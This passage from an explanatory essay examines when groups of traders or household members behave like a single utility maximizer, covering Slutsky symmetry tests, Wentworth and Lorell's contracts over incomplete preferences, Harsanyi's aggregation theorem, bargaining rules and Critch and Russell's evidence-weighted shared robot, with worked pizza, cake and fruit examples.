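The weights inside families also seem to change over the long run. *Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) estimates that women's share of household resources rose by 12 to 13 percentage points relative to men's over the period, reaching about the same level. Changes related to women's bargaining power explain much of the rise. The estimate assumes that husbands and wives have separate shares, so it can't be used to test pooling. But if it is right, a utility function fitted to British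 families in 1978 would have been out of date by 2019, even if nobody's tastes had changed.

### A test that uses only prices

We can use prices to check for a single maximizer when nobody can move wealth. Suppose the price of mushrooms rises by a cent, and we give a shopper just enough money to make up for it. If the shopper then buys slightly more olives, they should buy more mushrooms by the same amount when the price of olives rises by a cent and we again compensate them. Economists call this Slutsky symmetry, and it holds for any single maximizer with a smooth demand. The test needs at least three goods, because with two the symmetry holds automatically.

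A group can violate the symmetry because a price change may also shift its welfare weights. For a couple who make efficient decisions, the violations are limited because two people have only one relative weight, and a price change can disturb the symmetry only by moving that weight. In general, if S is the table of compensated price effects and Sᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, then the rank of S − Sᵀ (its number of independent rows) is at most 2(H − 1) for a group of H people who decide efficiently. The rank is therefore zero for one person and at most two for a couple.

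Chiappori and Ekeland report that studies of household spending strongly reject symmetry for families but not for people who live alone. The couples' violations are consistent with the pattern for two people. These results do not depend on a reform that changed several things at once, so the main doubts about the child benefit studies do not apply to them. The results suggest that many couples manage their money efficiently without maximizing any single utility function.

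## Finding the gains a market passes up, and contracting to capture them

A market that no outsider can pump may still be poorer than it needs to be, because it can turn down offers that together would have made every trader better off. Soares illustrates this with two offers to Alice and Bob:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice vetoes the first offer and Bob vetoes the second, so they end up with what they had. If they had accepted both, Bob would have the same mushrooms as before and Alice would have two more peppers. She could then give one to Bob, leaving each with one more pepper than before. We can recognize this as a missed gain without comparing Alice's utility with Bob's.

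The outsider has taken nothing from them, so the missed gain is not a money pump. Petersen (2023) distinguishes the two faults in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss. It is opportunistic if, in addition, it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain even when its preferences allow it. The proof that a market is unexploitable does not show that it is opportunistic.

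Real traders would miss this gain only if something prevented side payments between them. In state 1 of the pepper market, a pepper is worth 1.5 mushrooms. Bob could accept his two mushrooms and give Alice 1.75 of them for her lost pepper, and both would gain from the first offer alone. On the second offer, Alice could give Bob two of her three peppers, which would more than make up for his lost mushrooms. Wentworth pointed out in their conversation that Soares was assuming such payments, and Soares replied that capable traders would fight to establish them.

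Soares then described a gain that needs no side payments. Suppose Alice and Bob cannot trade with each other, and a coin toss will decide which of two offers they get. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If each can veto, whoever would lose the dollar will block the offer, and they get nothing. If they agree before the toss to accept either offer, each gains $499,999.50 on average. The agreement has to be binding, because whoever stands to lose the dollar will still want to veto once the coin has landed. Wentworth and Lorell's argument for contracts concerns gains of this type.

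### Which gaps cost something

Some unranked pairs are harmless. The committee of two topping lovers loses nothing by refusing to swap pepperoni for mushroom, because it can exchange either one for a pizza with both.

Wentworth and Lorell test whether preferences are strongly incomplete, meaning that some option B is preferred to another option A, while a third option C is unranked against both. No three of the four pizzas fit this pattern. Adding a pizza with extra pepperoni would create such a trio if the mushroom lover didn't mind the extra, because the committee would prefer the new pizza to the ordinary pepperoni pizza but could not rank the mushroom pizza against either. Markets nearly always have strongly incomplete preferences, as the pepper market does when we describe it by who owns what.

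When a trio exists, some member vetoes the swap from A to C, and some member vetoes the swap from C to B. They can't be the same person, because someone who ranked A above C and C above B would rank A above B, and nobody in the group does. So each of the two can offer the other a concession.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* (Wentworth, 2023) summarizes the exchange. The group commits to accepting swaps from A to C and from C to B, with probabilities chosen so that C is exactly as likely as before. The only change is that B becomes more likely and A less likely, and the group prefers B to A.

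For a single offer, the arithmetic is short. Let a be the chance that the group holds A and someone offers C, and let c be the chance that it holds C and someone offers B. The members allow the first swap with probability x and the second with probability y, choosing them so that

a × x = c × y.

As much chance flows into C as out of it. A member whose utilities for A and B are u(A) and u(B) gains

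a × x × (u(B) − u(A)),

which is positive for everyone who prefers B and zero for anyone who is indifferent. Each gain is in the member's own units, so the members don't need a conversion rate to know that nobody loses. Wentworth had originally thought that the lack of such a rate would block any attempt to turn a market into one agent.

The contract needs both opportunities to have some chance of arising. If the group holds A and will never hold C when someone offers B, then a is positive but c is zero, and the member who dislikes C would give something up and get nothing in return.

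### Three offers of pizza

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and can each veto any change to it. There are five toppings, one of which is the favourite of both. These utilities fit their figures:

| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
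| Shared favourite | 4 | 4 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. John vetoes any swap to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap away from it. Mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy therefore correspond to A, B and C.

They start with cheese and receive three offers. Each offer is equally likely to be any of the five toppings, whatever they hold at the time. To find the chance that they end up with mushroom, we follow it from offer to offer:

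1. After the first offer, the chance is 0.2.
2. A mushroom pizza survives an offer of cheese, mushroom or anchovy, which has probability 0.6. There is also a 0.2 chance that they still have cheese, and then a 0.2 chance that someone offers mushroom. The chance after the second offer is (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.16.
3. The chance that they still have cheese is now 0.04, so the chance after the third offer is (0.16 × 0.6) + (0.04 × 0.2) = 0.104.

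The same method gives 0.232 for pepperoni, 0.168 for anchovy, 0.488 for the shared favourite and 0.008 for cheese.

Now suppose John agrees to always allow a swap from mushroom to anchovy. In return, David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni with probability 7/9. They make the random draw once, when they sign, and the result applies to all three offers.

The figure of 7/9 keeps the chance of anchovy where it was. With John's concession in place, that chance would be 0.224 if David always kept his veto and 0.152 if he always gave it up. Mixing the two gives

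(2/9 × 0.224) + (7/9 × 0.152) = 0.168.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | Each man's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With vetoes | 0.104 | 0.168 | 0.232 | 3.024 |
| With the contract | 0.056 | 0.168 | 0.280 | 3.072 |

The contract moves a probability of 0.048 from mushroom to pepperoni and leaves the chances of cheese and the shared favourite unchanged. Both men value pepperoni one unit more than mushroom, so each gains 0.048 units of expected utility.

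With these utilities, they didn't need the draw. If David simply gave up his veto, John's expected utility would be 3.104 and David's 3.056, and both would still do better than under the vetoes. But David's gain would then depend on how much more he likes anchovy than pepperoni. With the draw, they need to know only that both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

The gain is small enough that neither man would sign if drafting the contract cost him more than 0.048 of his units. In the comments on Wentworth's post, a reader described a similar exchange. It starts with a lottery that has a 10% chance of a good outcome, a 40% chance of a worse version of it and a 50% chance of something unranked. The exchange raises the chance of the good outcome to 40% and lowers the chance of the worse version to 10%. If arranging this makes the unranked outcome slightly worse, the new lottery is no longer better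 in every respect. An agent that refused to weigh any loss on one side of the gap against any gain on the other would then have no reason to make the exchange. The reader doubted that people are like this, and expected almost anyone to accept a dollar less in one outcome for a billion dollars more in the other. John and David maximize expected utility, so they would compare the cost with the gain.

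### When a veto has to lapse at random

In another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the draw matters. John and David have the same tastes as before, but they start with mushroom or anchovy at even odds. They then receive at most one offer, with a 60% chance of pepperoni, a 10% chance of anchovy and a 30% chance of no offer.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's expected utility | David's expected utility |
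|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.30 |
| Both drop their vetoes | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 2.35 | 2.10 |
| John drops his, David's lapses with probability 1/6 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.85 | 2.35 |

If both drop their vetoes, David loses 0.2. Offers of pepperoni are so much more common than offers of anchovy that he often gives up his favourite of the three, while John rarely gives anything up in return. If only John drops his veto, John loses 0.05, and if only David drops his, David loses 0.3. So no contract that always keeps or always drops each veto benefits both men.

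John's concession moves 0.05 of probability from mushroom to anchovy. David's would move 0.3 from anchovy to pepperoni, so he should make it one-sixth of the time. Each man then gains 0.05.

John gains if David's veto lapses with a probability above 1/12, and David gains if the probability is below 1/3, so any probability between those two would work, not just 1/6. John would like it close to 1/3 and David close to 1/12, so they have something to bargain over.

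They also have to sign before they know which pizza they start with. John would refuse if they knew it was mushroom, because David's concession would then be worthless to him, and David would refuse if they knew it was anchovy. David will want to break the contract if the pizza turns out to be anchovy and someone offers pepperoni after his veto has lapsed, so the contract works only if someone can make him keep it.

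### From contracts to a utility function

The contract argument turns into an argument about utility functions because a group with no strongly incomplete preferences already has one, at least over a finite list of options. Suppose a group's preferences contain no cycle and no trio of the troublesome sort. Then:

1. Sort the options into classes, putting two options in the same class if the group prefers neither.
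2. This never produces a conflict. If the group has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z, then it has none between X and Z either. Otherwise X, Z and Y would be a trio in which the group prefers one of X and Z to the other and cannot rank Y against either.
3. The group has a preference between any two options from different classes, and the preference always runs the same way between the same two classes. The classes therefore form a single line from worst to best.
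4. Number the classes along the line. An option's number is its utility.

The utility function gives options in the same class the same number, but the group may still refuse to swap them. These refusals are consistent with maximizing, because a maximizer can keep what it has when the alternative is no better. In such a list, an unranked pair behaves like a tie, because the group will prefer either option once it improves enough to move up a class.

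Wentworth and Lorell conclude that only preferences without strong incompleteness are stable. A group has reason to keep signing contracts as long as it has a troublesome trio. When none remains, no contract of this type can help, and the group has a utility function.

John and David reach this point with a single contract. If the draw removes David's veto, the swaps that the pair will accept give a complete ranking, with the shared favourite first, followed by pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom and cheese. If David keeps his veto, they still won't swap anchovy for pepperoni or pepperoni for anchovy, but they will now give up mushroom for either one. Anchovy and pepperoni can then have the same utility, with mushroom below them. In both cases, a single utility function describes the swaps that the pair accepts, but the draw determines which function it is.

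This does not show that the pair maximizes expected utility. The numbers rank the five toppings but don't determine whether the pair would choose a sure mushroom pizza over a gamble between cheese and pepperoni. To settle that, John and David would also have to agree on how to choose between lotteries. The argument gives capable agents a reason to sign, but it doesn't establish whether less capable agents would. Wentworth accepts that someone could design a not very smart agent with stable incomplete preferences, but thinks the interesting question is whether this is possible without seriously limiting the agent's abilities or the variety of its environment.

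### Shortsighted traders who sign farsighted contracts

Thornley objected that the result depends on a shortsighted veto rule. In the example with three offers, John judges each swap as though he will eat the pizza he accepts, even when two more offers are coming. But when he decides whether to sign the contract, he correctly works out his chances of ending up with each pizza after all three offers. Perhaps the contract only makes up for this shortsightedness, and traders who looked ahead from the start would gain nothing from it.

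We can check this by letting John and David look ahead while keeping their vetoes. Each now vetoes a swap if it would lower his expected utility after the last offer, taking into account the vetoes that both men will use later. With one offer still to come, the pizzas are worth this much to them:

| Pizza in hand | Worth to John | Worth to David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Mushroom | 2.6 | 1.8 |
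| Anchovy | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Pepperoni | 3.2 | 2.4 |

John still vetoes the swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David still vetoes the one from anchovy to pepperoni. Foresight also adds vetoes. Cheese is the worst pizza to eat, but both men will trade it for anything, whereas mushroom and anchovy are harder to trade away. John therefore refuses to swap cheese for anchovy until the last offer, and David refuses to swap it for mushroom.

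John's expected utility is then 3.056 and David's is 2.832. They end up with cheese 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.8% when they were shortsighted. The contract gives each of them 3.072, so both would still sign it, and David now has more reason to. Thornley is right that Wentworth and Lorell made the comparison with shortsighted traders, but in this example foresight doesn't replace the contract, because neither man can count on the other's concession without one.

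The objection has more force against a single agent with incomplete preferences. John likes anchovy less than mushroom, so he has a reason to veto the swap. A single agent that can't rank the two has no such reason, and could accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni without anyone making a concession. How it behaves depends partly on what a missing preference means. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, treats an agent as lacking a preference if it chooses between the options at random, and contrasts this with the view of Wentworth and Lorell, among others, that such an agent keeps what it has. Thornley criticizes that view because some choices have no obvious status quo. A market always has one, because the traders already own things, so the view suits markets better than agents in general.

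Foresight also changes what an observer can learn from the trades. John refuses to give up cheese for anchovy because of what he can exchange the cheese pizza for, so his refusal doesn't show that he prefers to eat cheese. Philosophers call this instrumental value, as opposed to the final value of something wanted for its own sake. The test for strong incompleteness is about final value, so if it is applied to swaps made while the traders expected more offers, it could indicate a gap that doesn't exist or miss one that does. Alice might likewise give up a pepper because she expected three in return, which would not mean that she cared about Bob's mushrooms.

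The contract itself can be instrumental in this sense when there are three offers, but not when there is only one. With three, John may accept anchovy only because it might later become pepperoni. In the one-offer example, a mushroom pizza that becomes anchovy stays anchovy, and John is worse off. He gains in a different case, where they start with anchovy and David lets it become pepperoni. The contract therefore works like insurance, since they agree to it before they know which of them it will make worse off.

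### Two pumps at even odds

Thornley also questioned whether committing in advance always helps, using a case with two equally likely money pumps. To illustrate with the earlier choice between teaching in a home town and cooking on a ship, suppose each job is also available with an extra dollar of pay, and neither version of one job can be ranked against either version of the other.

- In one pump, the person turns down teaching with the extra dollar, and then has to choose between ordinary teaching and the ordinary ship job.
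- In the other, the person turns down the ship job with the extra dollar, and then faces the same choice.

The mistake in the first pump is taking the teaching job, because the person could have had that job and an extra dollar, and the mistake in the second is taking the ship job. Someone who tosses a coin at the final choice makes the mistake half the time.

Suppose the person commits, before knowing which pump is coming, to choosing the ship job over the teaching job. This prevents a dominated outcome in the first pump but guarantees one in the second, so the overall chance of a dominated outcome is still one-half. Committing to the teaching job, or to choosing by some other lottery, would do no better. If the first pump had an 80% chance, committing to the ship job would reduce the chance of a dominated outcome to 20%. So such a commitment helps only if the person thinks one pump is more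 likely than the other.

The case depends on the person passing up the better-paid job at the start. Someone who had committed to the ship job and looked ahead would never turn down that job plus an extra dollar and then take the job later without the dollar. So the case shows that filling in one missing ranking may not help a shortsighted agent, but it doesn't show that a full ranking combined with foresight would fail.

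The case also doesn't undermine Wentworth and Lorell's contract, because that contract is built around the odds of the various offers. But it does cast doubt on the prediction that agents will complete their preferences before they know what they will face. The person could wait until the final choice and then refuse whichever job they had already turned down at better pay. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley proposed a general rule of this kind, and later argued that agents that can make a plan and stick to it have no reason to complete their preferences in advance. Alice and Bob can't adopt such a plan as easily as one person can, because following it may require one of them to accept a loss for the other's benefit.

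### A profit for whoever arranges the contract

Wentworth and Lorell end with a challenge to economists. They argue that if a market has no representative agent, its traders are missing gains, and someone could profit by arranging the contract that captures them. An economist who believes that markets leave few profits unclaimed should therefore be reluctant to say that markets have no utility function.

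The pepper market shows how large the profit could be. Alice and Bob reach state 1 if the cart of peppers and mushrooms is Alice's, and state 2 if it is Bob's. Suppose that, before the cart arrives, both think it is equally likely to belong to either of them. Alice and Bob then each have an expected utility of 3.66, the average of their own utilities in the two states.

Before the cart arrives, a broker offers them a contract under which Alice will end up with 60 peppers and 30 mushrooms, and Bob with 30 peppers and 60 mushrooms, whoever owns the cart. This gives each of them a utility of 3.86. The broker could keep 16 peppers and 16 mushrooms, divide the rest in the same proportions, and still leave both better off than without the contract.

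The contract also removes the market's path dependence on the cart. A mushroom is now worth one pepper whoever owns the cart, and the market's response to an outsider's offer no longer reveals whose cart it was. In terms of the joint utility function, the contract fixes Alice's weight at one-half, and the market maximizes

0.5 ln P + 0.5 ln M,

where P and M are its total peppers and mushrooms.

Wentworth's earlier point that traders won't vote to redistribute their wealth still holds once the cart has arrived, because its owner would refuse to share. But the model in *Why Subagents?* allowed only direct trades, and left out agreements to share that traders make before they know who will own the cart.

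Nobody needs the broker in what economists call a complete market, where people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Here those claims would include tickets that pay in peppers or mushrooms if the cart is Alice's, and Alice and Bob could have used them to insure each other. Real markets lack many such claims, including claims on most future wages. A broker who tried to arrange the missing contracts would have to find out each person's prospects and make the winners pay. The parties would also have to agree roughly on the odds, because people who disagree may prefer to bet, as Alice and Bob did on the rain, and a bet makes their shares of the wealth less equal rather than more. If all this costs more than the gain, the broker can't profit, and the market can go on without a utility function.

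The challenge is also narrower than its wording suggests. Some economists who say that no representative agent exists mean only that none of a convenient type exists. Jackson and Yariv's couple can lack such a representative and still maximize a joint utility function, in which case a broker has nothing to sell them. The contract covers only events still uncertain when the traders signed it. If Alice already owns the cart when the broker arrives, she has no reason to share it, and the market keeps the preferences that her wealth gives it until the next unexpected event.

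## Choosing a joint goal and holding the traders to it

The contract over the cart gave Alice and Bob a joint utility function, but only for one event. To act as one maximizer in everything they do, the members of a group have to agree on a joint goal, on how much each member counts in it, and on what to do when their predictions differ. They also have to keep the agreement even if it turns out to make one of them worse off.

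### Why the goal has to be a weighted sum

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that such a group has little choice about the form of its goal. Harsanyi's aggregation theorem rests on three assumptions:

- Each member's preferences among lotteries satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every member finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

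The members must also agree on the chances in each lottery. Then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect its choices. As stated, the third assumption allows negative weights, so the group could count a member's loss as a gain. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) rules this out by also requiring the group to find an option at least as good as another whenever every member does.

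*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) explains the proof with an example of dividing fruit between two people. Suppose Alice and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 to each and a coconut 0. An apple has utility 0.6 to Alice, and a strawberry has utility 0.8 to Bob. The group's utility is set at 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts.

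1. Compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Alice the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives both of them coconuts. In the second, heads gives Alice the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Alice a coconut and Bob the strawberry.
2. Alice has a 50% chance of the apple in both, and Bob has a 50% chance of the strawberry in both. Neither prefers one toss to the other, so the group doesn't either. Its utility for giving out both fruits must therefore equal its utility for the apple alone plus its utility for the strawberry alone, where "alone" means that the other person gets a coconut.
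3. Alice is indifferent between the apple and a 60% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob has a coconut in any case, the group is indifferent too. The apple alone is therefore worth 0.6 × w to the group, where w is its utility for giving Alice a banana and Bob a coconut.
4. In the same way, the strawberry alone is worth 0.8 × v, where v is the group's utility for giving Bob a banana and Alice a coconut. The group's utility for giving out both fruits is 0.6w + 0.8v.

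The same steps work for any other fruit, so the group's utility is always w times Alice's plus v times Bob's. This proof assumes that any fruit for Alice can be paired with any fruit for Bob. Hänni's version uses linear algebra and doesn't need that assumption.

The second assumption includes Completeness, which a market doesn't satisfy. *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, drops Completeness and obtains a set of weighted sums instead of a single one. The veto rule fits this description, because Alice and Bob both accept a change exactly when it doesn't lower w × (Alice's utility) + (1 − w) × (Bob's utility) for any w from 0 to 1. To become one maximizer, they have to pick a single w.

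### Ten cakes for two people

Richard Ngo, an independent AI researcher, doubts that members would want a goal of this form. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes, and each one's utility is simply the number of cakes they get. If Alice gets a cakes, the joint utility is

w × a + (1 − w) × (10 − a).

If w is above 1/2, this is highest when Alice gets all ten cakes, and if w is below 1/2, it is highest when Bob does. At exactly 1/2 every division is equally good, so no weight makes the group prefer five cakes each. At that weight, an outsider could decide who gets everything by offering the group one extra crumb.

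One reply is that few people value a tenth cake as much as the first. If utility is the logarithm of the number of cakes, the joint utility is highest when Alice gets 10w of them, so equal weights give five each and a small change in the weights changes the split only slightly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that, under Harsanyi's theorem, a group's attitude to inequality depends on its members' attitude to risk. Someone whose utility equals the number of cakes is indifferent between a sure five and a coin toss for all ten. If the traders would prefer the sure five, their utility functions are curved, and the joint goal will tend to share the cakes out.

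People with linear utilities may benefit from the lopsided rule. Suppose that on half of all days a baker can get either ten cakes to Alice or eight to Bob, and on the other days either eight to Alice or ten to Bob. If the baker always splits the work evenly, each of them averages 4.5 cakes a day. If the baker always supplies whoever is easier to reach, each averages five. Ngo accepts this arithmetic but objects that it depends on ideal conditions. Alice and Bob would each have a reason to misreport how hard they are to supply, and either would have a reason to leave after learning they would get no more cakes. A different joint utility function would not remove these problems of honesty and enforcement.

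### When the group prefers a coin toss

Curved utilities don't help when the good is indivisible. Suppose two castaways signal a passing boat that has one free seat, and no other boat will come. Each has utility 1 for the seat and 0 for staying behind. With equal weights, the joint utility is 1 whoever gets the seat, so a coin toss also has an expected joint utility of 1. A maximizer of this sum is indifferent between tossing a coin and seating the first castaway it sees, but many people would think the toss is better because it gives each castaway a chance. The economist Peter Diamond made this objection to Harsanyi in 1967.

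A group that strictly prefers the toss violates Independence. If it finds the two results equally good, replacing one with the other as a lottery prize should make no difference, so a toss between them should be exactly as good as either. The expected utility of a toss is an average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't be higher than both.

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI safety, accepts this consequence and gives up Independence. In Garrabrant's example, a married couple are choosing where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta, the husband prefers Boston, and he has an 80% chance of a job in California that he would love. Suppose they choose the option with the highest product of their expected gains over living apart, and California is worth 2 to her and 10 to him.

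| Plan | Her expected gain | His expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if he gets the job, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

Without the job, they would choose Boston. Once both plans include the same 80% chance of California, they switch to Atlanta, because he already does so well on average that the remaining 20% chance should favor her.

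This seems to expose the couple to a money pump. If the job falls through, an outsider could offer to move them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny, and a couple who considered only the cities still available would pay. Garrabrant replies that they would refuse, because the plan gave the husband a good chance of moving to California, and in return he can accept a loss if the job falls through. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* defends Independence as a requirement of rationality, but this pump works only on people who abandon their plan.

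They can still miss out by keeping to the plan if he could pay her enough to make moving to Boston better for both. Garrabrant assumes that no such payment is possible, which is more plausible for a choice of home than for a trade in mushrooms.

The couple could also recover a utility function by counting "Atlanta after losing a chance of California" as a different option from plain Atlanta. As with the traveller who had come from Washington or Philadelphia, this is reasonable if they have an independent reason to care about the difference, as a couple who value fairness between them do. But their utility function would then depend on more than where they live, and an observer who knew only their tastes in cities could not predict their choice.

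### Who sets the weights

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the members' utilities have no common unit that could determine them. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Soares concedes that nobody can work out the weights from the utility functions alone, and proposes basing the weights on what the members consider fair.

The best-known bargaining rule, John Nash's from 1950, picks the deal with the highest product of the members' gains over having no deal. The couple followed this rule. Rescaling Alice's utility multiplies every product by the same number, so it doesn't change which deal the rule picks. For simple bargains, Soares suggests another rule, which gives each member a utility halfway between the utilities of their best and worst deals. Rescaling doesn't change which deal that rule picks either.

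Suppose Alice and Bob will receive $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and nothing otherwise. Alice's utility is her number of dollars, and Bob's is the square root of his.

- Under Nash's rule they maximize a × √(100 − a), where a is Alice's share. This gives her $66.67 and Bob $33.33.
- Under the halfway rule, Alice needs $50. Bob's utility ranges from 0 to 10, so he needs a utility of 5, which takes only $25. The remaining $25 belongs to nobody.

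A natural repair is to give both members the same fraction of their best possible gain, making that fraction as large as the money allows. Economists call this the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. If the fraction is f, Alice gets 100f dollars and Bob gets 100f², so f + f² = 1 and f is about 0.618.

| Rule | Alice | Bob | Bob's weight if Alice's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | $66.67 | $33.33 | 11.5 |
| Halfway | $50.00 | $25.00 | none, since $25 is left over |
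| Equal fractions | $61.80 | $38.20 | 12.4 |

The last column shows the weight at which a maximizer of the weighted sum would choose that division. The members can therefore agree on a deal instead of agreeing on weights directly. They can infer the weights from the deal, then use them in the joint utility function to make other choices. This doesn't work in cases like the ten cakes, where equal weights fit every division.

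Because both repaired rules are reasonable, Alice and Bob may each insist on a different one. If Alice insists on Nash's rule and Bob on equal fractions, their demands total $104.87, which is more than the $100 available, and they get nothing. The result also depends on what each would get without a deal. If Alice could make $40 on her own, Nash's rule would give her $80 of the $100, so each member has a reason to improve their own alternatives before the talks or to damage the other's.

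If Bob valued every dollar equally, as Alice does, all the rules would give them $50 each. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that, more generally, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules agree when members have enough of some shared resource to compensate one another for any move from one deal to another. Both rules then maximize the total gain and split it equally. Members without money could compensate one another by giving up some of their weight in the joint goal.

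Garrabrant's *Respecting your local preferences* applies Nash's approach to one person, two-thirds of whom wants to save the world and one-third of whom wants to play video games. Maximizing the product of the two parts' hours, each raised to the power of that part's weight, gives video games a third of the time, whereas using a weighted sum of the hours would give all the time to saving the world.

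### Members who expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the members agree about probabilities. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) asked what happens when members disagree. The two were thinking of machines that several people, companies or countries would own together, and hoped that attractive terms for sharing might keep countries from racing to build their own.

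In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each has utility 30 for a whole cake, 20 for half and 0 for none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each has a utility of 20. If it gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects

(0.9 × 30) + (0.1 × 0) = 27.

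Both prefer the second policy, but a robot that looked at the cake and then maximized a sum with fixed weights could not follow it. The robot would always give Alice the whole cake if her weight were above 2/3, give Bob the whole cake if her weight were below 1/3, and cut the cake in half if her weight were in between. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3 it could break ties by colour, but either Alice or Bob would still expect less than 27.

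Critch and Russell proved that an efficient policy must change the members' weights as evidence comes in. At each step, the robot multiplies each member's starting weight by the probability that member had given to everything the robot has seen so far. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the new weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving the whole cake to Alice is then worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, and cutting it is worth 20. Harsanyi's result is the special case in which the members agree about the chances, so they all give the same probability to what happens and the ratio of their weights stays the same.

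Alice's share of the wealth followed the same rule when she and Bob bet on the rain, rising from 50% to 70% after one wet day. If they set up a robot with equal weights before the month with 18 rainy days, by the end of that month it would give Alice's interests about 161 times as much weight as Bob's.

Whether this robot still maximizes one utility function depends on what counts as an outcome. Critch and Russell show that its policy is the best one for a single imaginary problem. In that problem, a coin toss, biased according to the starting weights, determines whether the robot is in the world Alice expects, with her utility function, or the world Bob expects, with his. The robot is not told which, and maximizes its average utility. It has one objective throughout, so it has no reason to reverse its plan.

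We can put this in more ordinary terms by giving the robot a 50% belief in each colour and a utility function that depends on both the colour and the division. It has no utility function over the division alone, because it gives Alice everything for one colour and Bob everything for the other, although neither of them cares about the colour.

The bet also lowers Alice's and Bob's total expected utility under any single estimate of the chance of red, from 40 if they share to 30. If both colours are equally likely, each gets 15 on average instead of 20. They agree to the bet only because each thinks the other is mistaken. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree after taking them into account, so a group that could settle its disagreement by talking should do that first.

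### Lying, and refusing to lose

All of this requires the members to know one another's utilities, and usually the only way to find out is to ask. In the division of $100, Bob's share under Nash's rule is small because each extra dollar adds less to his utility than the last. If he pretended to value every dollar equally, the rule would give him $50 instead of $33.33, and Alice could not detect the lie by watching him spend the money.

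A better rule can't remove this problem entirely. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each know privately what a good is worth to them, and it isn't certain in advance that they should trade, no voluntary arrangement can capture every gain from trade without outside money. Suppose the good's value to each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher. Under the best arrangement, they trade only when it is at least 25 cents higher, and they capture about 84% of the available gain. Even rational traders would miss the rest, because an arrangement that captured it would reward them for lying about what the good is worth to them.

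The castaways show what can go wrong after an honest agreement. Before the toss, both prefer a fair coin to a fight over the seat. After it, the loser has nothing more to gain from the agreement and may fight anyway. If they were tossing for a weekly treat, the loser would have a reason to protect next week's toss, and the winner could offer some compensation. Here the boat leaves and the two never deal with each other again. The loser couldn't rely on a promise by the winner to send help, because by assumption no other boat will come.

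Even castaways who cared only about fairness would need a way to stop tossing a coin. If they prefer a toss to giving either of them the seat outright, they will prefer to toss again after the first toss picks a winner, and will keep tossing until the boat leaves without them. To avoid this, they have to count the first toss as having already given both a fair chance, as the couple counted the lost chance of California.

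Members could prevent reneging by handing their resources to a machine that maximizes the joint goal and that none of them can stop. A member who lost a bet then couldn't back out, but nobody could fix a mistake either, whether they had set a weight wrong, a member had lied, or the utility functions had left out something that later mattered. Critch and Russell note that their scheme works only if members are still willing to uphold the deal after its bets have been settled. They leave the case where members keep some control of the machine for later work.

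### Would capable traders find a way?

Soares expects them to. Soares recommends imagining that the traders are as clever as you are and badly want more goods, then asking whether they could somehow end up richer. If they could, you shouldn't rely on an argument that they won't. Soares adds that traders with a better decision theory, who choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons like them, could keep some agreements without side payments.

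A reader of the dialogue objected that such channels take a lot of resources to build. The reader compared distant parts of a mind to a villager in medieval France who wants to send $10 to a villager in China. The payment would have to pass through a chain of intermediaries and currency changes, and every intermediary would have to find it worthwhile. People can usually arrange one very important trade like this, but not every small one at once. Reasoning about what the other party would do is also hard when the two parties understand little of each other, so they can't easily work out what they would both agree to. The reader thought that intelligence reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them.

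Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect AI agents that search, negotiate and trade for people to reduce transaction costs dramatically. Lower costs would make more contracts worth signing, but would not by themselves stop anyone from lying about their utilities.

A puzzle in the economics of contracts bears on Soares's claim. In *More is Less*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) point out that people leave out clauses that would be easy to write and seem useful. Few contracts in 2020 covered a pandemic, and they knew of no evidence that people had since rushed to add such clauses. Their explanation is that a clause for one event affects what people feel entitled to when other events occur.

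Suppose a grower supplies mushrooms to a restaurant, which normally collects them but sometimes needs them delivered. The contract could set the delivery charge in frosty weather at $16.

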